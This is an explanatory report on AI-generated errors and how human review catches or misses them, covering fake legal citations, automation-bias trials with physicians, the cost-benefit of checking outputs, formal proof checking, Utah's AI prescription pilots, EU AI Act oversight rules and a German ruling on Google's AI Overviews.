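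Most penalties are modest. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction. The 158 entries that give a sum have a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, though these sums can include the other side's legal fees. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest once the problem came to light. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

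The database can't provide an error rate because it counts only detected cases and nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. It also covers the United States better than most countries because US court records are easier to get.

The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and doesn't consider the total large. This fits Queen and Zou's finding that the newest models rarely invent citations. But the latest figures are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than its fourth-quarter total, so some of the additions must have been older decisions.

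Subtler mistakes may also be replacing the fake cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. The cases they cited were real, so looking up the citations would not have revealed these mistakes.

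Even fake cases can get past lawyers who have good reason to look for them. In a June 2026 article quoted by Currier (2026), the ABA Journal reported that courts had begun to admonish lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' filings. Later that month, Masnick (2026) reported that lawyers for a US campaign group, already caught citing fake cases, had included more of them in their corrected brief.

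### A government report and the scientific literature

In July 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page review of a computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 for the review. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, drew attention to errors in the review, which cited academic papers that did not exist and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it named.

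In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. All of them had received training, which covered the importance of checking output against its sources. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive apologized and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear whether the reviewers overlooked the errors or barely checked, but their training didn't ensure that they caught every error.

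Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of its fee, according to a press release from the Greens (2025), an Australian political party. The firm said the corrections did not affect the findings. The next month, Fortune (2025) reported on suspected fabricated research in another Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

Scientific publishing has the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations. These were spread thinly across many papers, but were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers by small teams of early-career authors. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction. Looking up a reference takes about a minute, so most of these errors probably survived because nobody checked. The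 rate may have fallen since, as newer models invent fewer references.

### When professionals review wrong advice

Researchers test whether professionals notice errors in AI advice by deliberately adding some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a version in which the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

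Physicians who saw only the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

The adjusted loss on the flawed cases was probably about 28 points, twice the overall loss, since only half of the cases contained errors. This assumes the other half were unaffected. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did may have been even larger.

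However, the comparison group received good advice, so some of the 28 points may reflect the second group's lack of good advice rather than harm from the errors. An earlier experiment with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct AI advice made them much more accurate than they had been on their own, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate.

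Experience reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were categories rather than written explanations, so these results may not apply to chatbots.

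The Pakistani trial doesn't show whether AI training helped, because all the physicians had received it, but errors clearly still misled some of them. Warnings tied to a particular answer look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 72 physicians, who could all consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations again contained planted errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light indicating how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other.

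The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial also combined a general warning with a specific one, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The specific warning seems more likely to have helped, because physicians can't tell from a general accuracy figure which three cases to distrust.

Explanations don't always help people judge AI answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI recommendation doesn't consistently protect people from wrong recommendations, and sometimes makes them trust those more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment with GPT-4 in which physicians who read step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the model's standard output. The steps may have helped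 by giving physicians something to compare with the image. However, the higher average accuracy doesn't establish that they caught more of the model's mistakes.

### Why rare errors are hard to find

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, where crews relied on automated systems and stopped looking at other instruments. *Black Box Warning* describes the same pattern in medicine. When software wrongly reported an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases. The usual explanation is that people look less hard for other evidence when they are given an answer. The bias is also stronger when an answer is harder to verify.

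Relying on a machine is sometimes sensible. If a model is right 98% of the time, the chance that a reviewer finds no errors in the first 50 outputs is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A reviewer who finds none could reasonably start to read faster, which makes it easier to miss the next error.

A better model can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching errors. Suppose a model gets 10% of its outputs wrong and a watchful reviewer catches 90% of the errors, leaving 1% of outputs wrong. If a newer model gets only 2% wrong but the reviewer relaxes and catches half the errors, 1% of outputs are still wrong after review. In the trials, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong once the planted errors began. Reviewers in ordinary work encounter errors far less often, so they might catch a smaller share of them.

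Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to catch. A model's false sentences usually read as smoothly as its true ones, whereas a colleague who doesn't know something often writes vaguely or leaves a gap that a reader can notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

Members of the public have even less information for judging whether an answer is true. In a Pew Research Center survey, a third of Americans who get news from chatbots said they generally find it difficult to tell what is true in that news, and 24% said they find it easy. These answers measure confidence, so those who find it easy are not necessarily better at it.

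### What checking costs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. The reviewer finds 14 of the 20 errors and misses 6. At three minutes per output, the review takes 50 hours, or about three and a half hours per error found. A second reviewer who catches 70% of the remaining errors would find about 4 more in another 50 hours, or about 12 hours per error.

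Whether the model saves time depends mainly on how long an output takes to check compared with how long it takes to produce by hand. Let T be the minutes a person needs to do the task, g the minutes needed to give the model its instructions, and c the minutes needed to check the result. If the person redoes the 1.4% of outputs in which the reviewer finds an error, using the model saves time only when

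g + c + 0.014T < T

If a task takes 10 minutes by hand, 1,000 outputs take 167 hours. With a model, if each output needs 1 minute of instructions and a three-minute check, the total is about 4.1 minutes per output, or 69 hours for all 1,000. If the reviewer has to open and read the sources and the check takes 10 minutes, the total is 186 hours, which is longer than doing the work by hand. The model stops saving time when a check takes more than about 8.9 minutes.

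Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing something that was right. If the reviewer in this example wrongly changes 1% of the 980 good outputs, that adds about 10 errors to the 6 that remain. The total is then about 16, which is not much better than the original 20.

The price of a check depends on the kind of error. For legal work, Hicks lists what it takes to find each one:

| Mistake in a legal document | What finds it |
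|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | An automatic lookup in a database of court records |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| Another court has overturned the case | A service that tracks later decisions, usually a paid one |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers a program that compares every citation in a document with a collection of more than 18 million. By contrast, judging whether an argument harms the client takes much of the knowledge needed to write it. As models invent fewer cases, the program catches fewer errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors takes that kind of knowledge to find.

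People who never used the model sometimes bear the cost of catching its errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered false AI-generated citations in his filings. Without the order, the other side would have had to pay for its own checking.

Faster drafting can also make checking the bottleneck. If a model triples the number of drafts a team produces each week, and each draft takes as long to check as before, the team needs three times as many hours of review. Without those hours, some drafts wait or go out unchecked.

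### When the reviewer knows less than the model

A reviewer may be less likely than the model to know the right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases each. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

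The physicians who had the model evidently failed to use much of what it could offer. Some may have rejected good advice or asked the wrong questions. If a model is usually right where its reviewer is wrong, the reviewer's changes could do more harm than good. This is not a reason for hospitals to drop the review, because these cases came fully written up, while a physician with a real patient can notice facts that nobody gave the model. But a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an answer is right if the reviewer could not have judged it independently.

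*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than more experienced reviewers do. A 2026 simulation in breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that more training strongly protected radiology residents against this error, though it involved only about 20 residents. Less experienced people also often have the most to gain from a model, since it can do work they can't yet do themselves.

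Errors in low-resource languages are similarly hard to catch. If a health service uses a model to write notices in Wolof because none of its staff write the language, none of them can check the notices. Translating the notices back into English does not always reveal mistakes in the Wolof, and models were poor at proofreading in the tests by Burkert and colleagues.

The service could hire a Wolof speaker, but that person would also need to understand the medical content. If the error rate in Wolof were 5% and the only available reviewer caught 30% of the errors, 35 of every 1,000 notices would still be wrong, compared with 6 in the earlier example. A community with few reviewers can end up with more errors even if the model is only moderately worse in its language.

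### Using a second model as the checker

A second model can check text faster than a person and without getting bored. The traffic lights in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were based on accuracy ratings averaged across three models from different families. The lights showed physicians where to look, but the physicians still made the decision. This is good evidence that models can help people review, but the researchers had planted the errors. The checking models might be especially likely to make a real ChatGPT mistake themselves, which isn't true of a mistake that a researcher inserts.

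A second model catches fewer errors when it would make the same ones as the first. In the earlier example of 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, suppose the checking model catches 70% of the errors it wouldn't make itself and none of those it would. If the two models share no errors, 6 remain. If they share half, the checker misses all 10 shared errors and 3 of the others, so 13 remain. Models do share many errors, as the results of Kelly and colleagues and of Ashuach and colleagues showed.

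*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured how much a review by a different model helps, using 900 review sessions on code and documents with planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. Fresh reviews by the same model did best on code, and reviews by a different model did best on documents.

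A second model therefore seems to help, though the pair still missed more than four errors in ten. The size of the gain is uncertain because it depends heavily on which runs are compared. Three runs of the same-model review matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published pairing was among the more favourable. All the material was in Korean, and nobody checked by hand whether the scoring program had matched the reviewers' comments to the right errors.

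Results from scientific peer review are less encouraging. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one deliberate error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of cases. Most of its failures involved inconsistent numbers or reversed cause and effect. Sometimes it noted the error while working but left it out of the final review. It ran on a small, 8-billion-parameter model, and a frontier model might do considerably better. A separate audit of two models, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), concludes that current models can usefully generate comments under human oversight but are not suitable for screening papers or checking figures. It recommends explicitly telling the model to verify claims, which takes little effort and helps somewhat.

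A human evaluator and GPT-5 also missed different errors in one small comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), the evaluator found four errors in how published studies presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these, a miscalculated percentage, and three that the evaluator had missed. It overlooked two faulty Venn diagrams and a wrong label in a table.

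## When can a model be used without a person checking every output?

A review takes time and misses some errors, so it isn't always worth doing. It makes sense to skip the check when the expected loss from the errors a reviewer would have caught is smaller than the cost of the review. Let e be the model's error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, L the average loss from one of those errors, and c the cost of checking one output. Skipping is then the better choice when

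e × d × L < c

### An email and a prescription

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so the reviewer catches an error in 1.4% of outputs. All figures here are made up. If reading a draft email takes a minute, worth about $1, the check is worth doing only if the average error costs more than $1/0.014, or about $71. If the email proposes a meeting, a wrong day might waste $20 of people's time. The check would prevent an average loss of 28 cents, so the sender can skip it. If the email quotes a price and a wrong price costs $1,000 on average, the check prevents an average loss of $14, so the sender should read the draft.

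A doctor's check of a prescription might cost $10, in which case it breaks even when a wrong prescription causes an average loss of $714. If one wrong prescription in 50 causes harm worth $100,000, the average loss is at least $2,000 and each check prevents at least $28 of loss on average, so the doctor should check. With a mild acne cream, a wrong choice might cause sore skin and waste a tube, a loss of perhaps $200. Each check would then prevent only $2.80 of loss on average, less than it costs.

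Reviewers who spoil good outputs make checking less worthwhile. If they wrongly change 1% of the correct emails, the break-even loss rises from $71 to about $240.

The rule compares checking with not checking, so it doesn't settle whether to use the model at all. If a reviewer catches almost nothing, the rule implies skipping the review, but skipping it doesn't reduce the harm from errors. Suppose a model saves $30 on each of the riskier prescriptions. Without a check, its errors cost $40 per prescription, which is more than the model saves. With a check, the cost is $22 ($10 for the doctor's time and $12 for the errors the doctor misses), so the service is worth having.

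The person who decides whether to check a model's outputs often doesn't bear the loss when one is wrong. Someone who sends a confusing email usually has to sort it out, but a company that issues prescriptions pays for the reviews, while its patients suffer most of the harm from errors. Such a company will tend to skip too many checks unless the law or a contract makes it pay for its errors.

### Why an average error rate is not enough

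An average error rate can hide a group of outputs that are worth checking, even when checking every output is not. Suppose a company sends 10,000 messages, a wrong message costs $50, and a check costs $1 and catches 70% of errors. At an average error rate of 2%, each check would prevent an average of 70 cents of loss, so the company checks none. But suppose 9,500 messages are in English, with an error rate of 1%, and 500 are in Yoruba, with an error rate of 21%. Checking a Yoruba message would prevent an average of $7.35 of loss. Checking only those 500 would cost $500 and prevent about $3,700 of loss, if the company can find a Yoruba reviewer as good as its English one.

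Errors also cluster by topic and by user. For example, Claude models led on specialist knowledge but did poorly on voting logistics. A patient who leaves out a symptom is likely to get worse advice than one who describes them all.

Errors can also cluster. If a chatbot has the wrong registration deadline for one district, every voter there who asks may get the same wrong date. An average error rate is the same whether 200 wrong answers fall in one district or are scattered across a country, though only the concentrated errors could plausibly change a local result.

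Applying the rule to each group separately would fix this, but it requires an error rate for each group. For many languages and specialist topics, nobody has measured one, so checking outputs is the safer default until someone does.

### Output that a machine can check

Sometimes a computer can check every output, with almost no effort per check. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a proof written in its own formal language. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so a false proof is very unlikely to get past it.

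In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of this kind about the security of 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the code first. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years on the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system.

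In the same month, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, all by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians. The remaining nearly 400 need another kind of check. OpenAI warned in its notes that results without formal proofs might contain errors, as Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). Chen also gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so a model can produce proofs faster than people can read them.

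OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, so formal proofs would have exposed the problem before publication. The case is also a small example of clustering, since one error led to all three withdrawals. Three in 722 is the share that OpenAI withdrew within a day, so it is not an estimate of the error rate.

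A proof checker can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. Suppose a programmer asks only for a proof that a sorting program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is in order. The programmer also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

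Real statements have similar limits. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't establish that the library computes the right results or that larger inputs are safe, though someone who reads only that the library is "verified" could easily assume that it does.

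A person therefore still has to read the formal statements, but this is far less work than reading the proofs. In August, OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that an accompanying file lists twelve formal statements, which a reader can check instead of 249 pages. The file also lists the axioms behind each proof, which matters because someone who adds a convenient axiom can prove almost anything.

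Few jobs have a check this strong. Software tests and automatic citation lookups, for example, both let some errors through.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

When no automatic check is available, a developer can restrict the model to a narrow task and reduce oversight as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with acne treatment. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI system issues first prescriptions to adults in the state without a doctor's visit. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone.

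ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a system that can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. It can't invent a drug, but it can still pick the wrong one or misjudge a patient's acne. These limits reduce both the number of possible errors and the loss from an error, which brings the task closer to the earlier acne cream example.

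The next table shows the stages as Nolla Health described them in a blog post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
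| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician | Not given |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, Nolla Health needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

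Review after the fact suits this task because a physician can stop a badly chosen cream within days, usually before it does much harm. It would not suit a drug that can be dangerous from the first dose.

The thresholds are weaker evidence than they may seem. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6%, or 60 serious events among 10,000 patients. The real rate for acne creams is surely much lower, but we believe that because of decades of experience with the drugs. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since physicians who see the system's choice first may go along with it.

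Nolla Health reported before the launch that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. An earlier pilot in Utah gives some reason for caution about such figures. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure through Doctronic's AI system. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic's data showed a match with human doctors in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

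The two figures measure different things, and the sample was small. But if the 91% is about right, physicians objected to roughly 6 or 7 renewals for every 100 requests. A system with that record would not meet the 95% target for acne. Physicians were still reviewing the renewals when those results came out.

Unlike Nolla Health's thresholds, Doctronic's pilot assesses each class of drug separately. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class before the system can renew drugs in that class without them. Good results with blood pressure drugs therefore can't make up for bad results with diabetes drugs. The equivalent for acne would be to measure agreement separately for groups such as patients with darker skin, for whom a model that works from photographs might do worse.

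In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

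Utah's agreement with Nolla Health bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The company therefore can't leave patients with the whole loss from an error when it decides whether a review is worth the cost. The agreement lasts 12 months and isn't an endorsement by the state.

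### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A reviewer can do more good by reading the outputs most likely to be wrong. The rule also works for a single case, with p as the probability that this particular output is wrong. The case should go to a person when

p > c / (d × L)

For the riskier prescription, that means whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.7%, and for the acne cream, whenever it exceeds about 7%. As with the threshold for abstaining, a more serious error justifies more caution.

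The benefit depends on how well the software estimates p. If 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors and reviewers have time to read 100, a random 100 would include 2 errors on average. A detector could instead rank the outputs by how doubtful they are, so that reviewers read the 100 most doubtful. If its scores for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, those 100 would include nearly 6 errors at an AUROC of 0.7, roughly what the better probes for factual errors achieved, and 13 or 14 at an AUROC of 0.9. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors they read would find about 4 with the weaker detector and 9 or 10 with the stronger one, compared with 1 or 2 in the random sample.

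Even the stronger detector leaves 6 or 7 errors among the 900 outputs that nobody reads. Many of these will probably be false associations, which detectors tend to miss.

Fixed rules can catch some cases without relying on the model's confidence. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the licensing board, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), notes that Doctronic's system must pass complex cases and cases with conflicting information to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The rule for conflicting information works only when the conflict appears in the record, so it won't catch a conflict with a drug the patient didn't mention.

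### What a sample audit can miss

Once people stop checking every output, they usually inspect a random sample. A clean sample is reassuring, but it only limits how high the error rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is

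p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 checks without an error, the rate could therefore still be about 1%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 outputs a month would produce about 100 errors a month. The last column of the table allows for auditors who miss 30% of the errors in the outputs they check.

| Checks with no error found | Highest plausible error rate | If auditors catch 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
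| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

Clustered errors are particularly easy to miss. Suppose a model fails half the time for 1% of users and never for anyone else. A random sample of 300 outputs contains about three from those users, and there is a 22% chance that the sample contains no errors. An auditor who wants to rule out error rates above 1% in each of ten languages needs 300 clean checks per language, or 3,000 in all. The count starts again with each new version of the model, because the earlier checks were on a different system.

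An audit also does little to protect the people who receive the errors. When a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions, any particular bad one has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. The separate review of every side effect in Utah's third stage is therefore at least as important as the sample, although it begins only after a patient has noticed a problem.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

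Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so it may be enough for a person to check a sample of outputs and any cases escalated to them. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. For most uses, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An ordinary chatbot that drafts emails is not a high-risk system, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it.

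None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most of them, but the EU postponed them through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. Until then, companies have no agreed standard for how much human oversight is enough.

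### Who is liable for an unchecked answer

A German court has applied existing law to answers that nobody checks and held Google directly liable for false statements in them, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). Some of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a model writes above the search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The Munich Regional Court I issued an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26).

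German law had largely protected search engines from liability for what other people's pages contain. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), a Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews because they consist of newly written text, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a legal remedy. If Google repeats the claims, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

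Google argued that users can check the answers for themselves, but the court rejected this, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The argument is also weak in practice, since only a minority of ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In this case, the linked pages didn't support the claims, but the companies' reputations depended on every reader opening those pages.

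The ruling moves part of the loss in the decision rule from the people an answer harms to the company that publishes it. Google can't have a person read every overview, so it would have to use automatic filters or stop showing overviews for some searches. Blocking a known false claim is harder than removing a web page, because a model can generate the same claim in different words each time.

The ruling is not final. A Google spokesperson said the company was reviewing it, and Security Management (2026) reports that Google will appeal. In Germany, injunction cases like this one end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could settle the question nationally only through an ordinary lawsuit. The ruling concerns damaging falsehoods about identifiable companies, so a user who loses money by following a wrong answer about a tax deadline would need a different legal argument.
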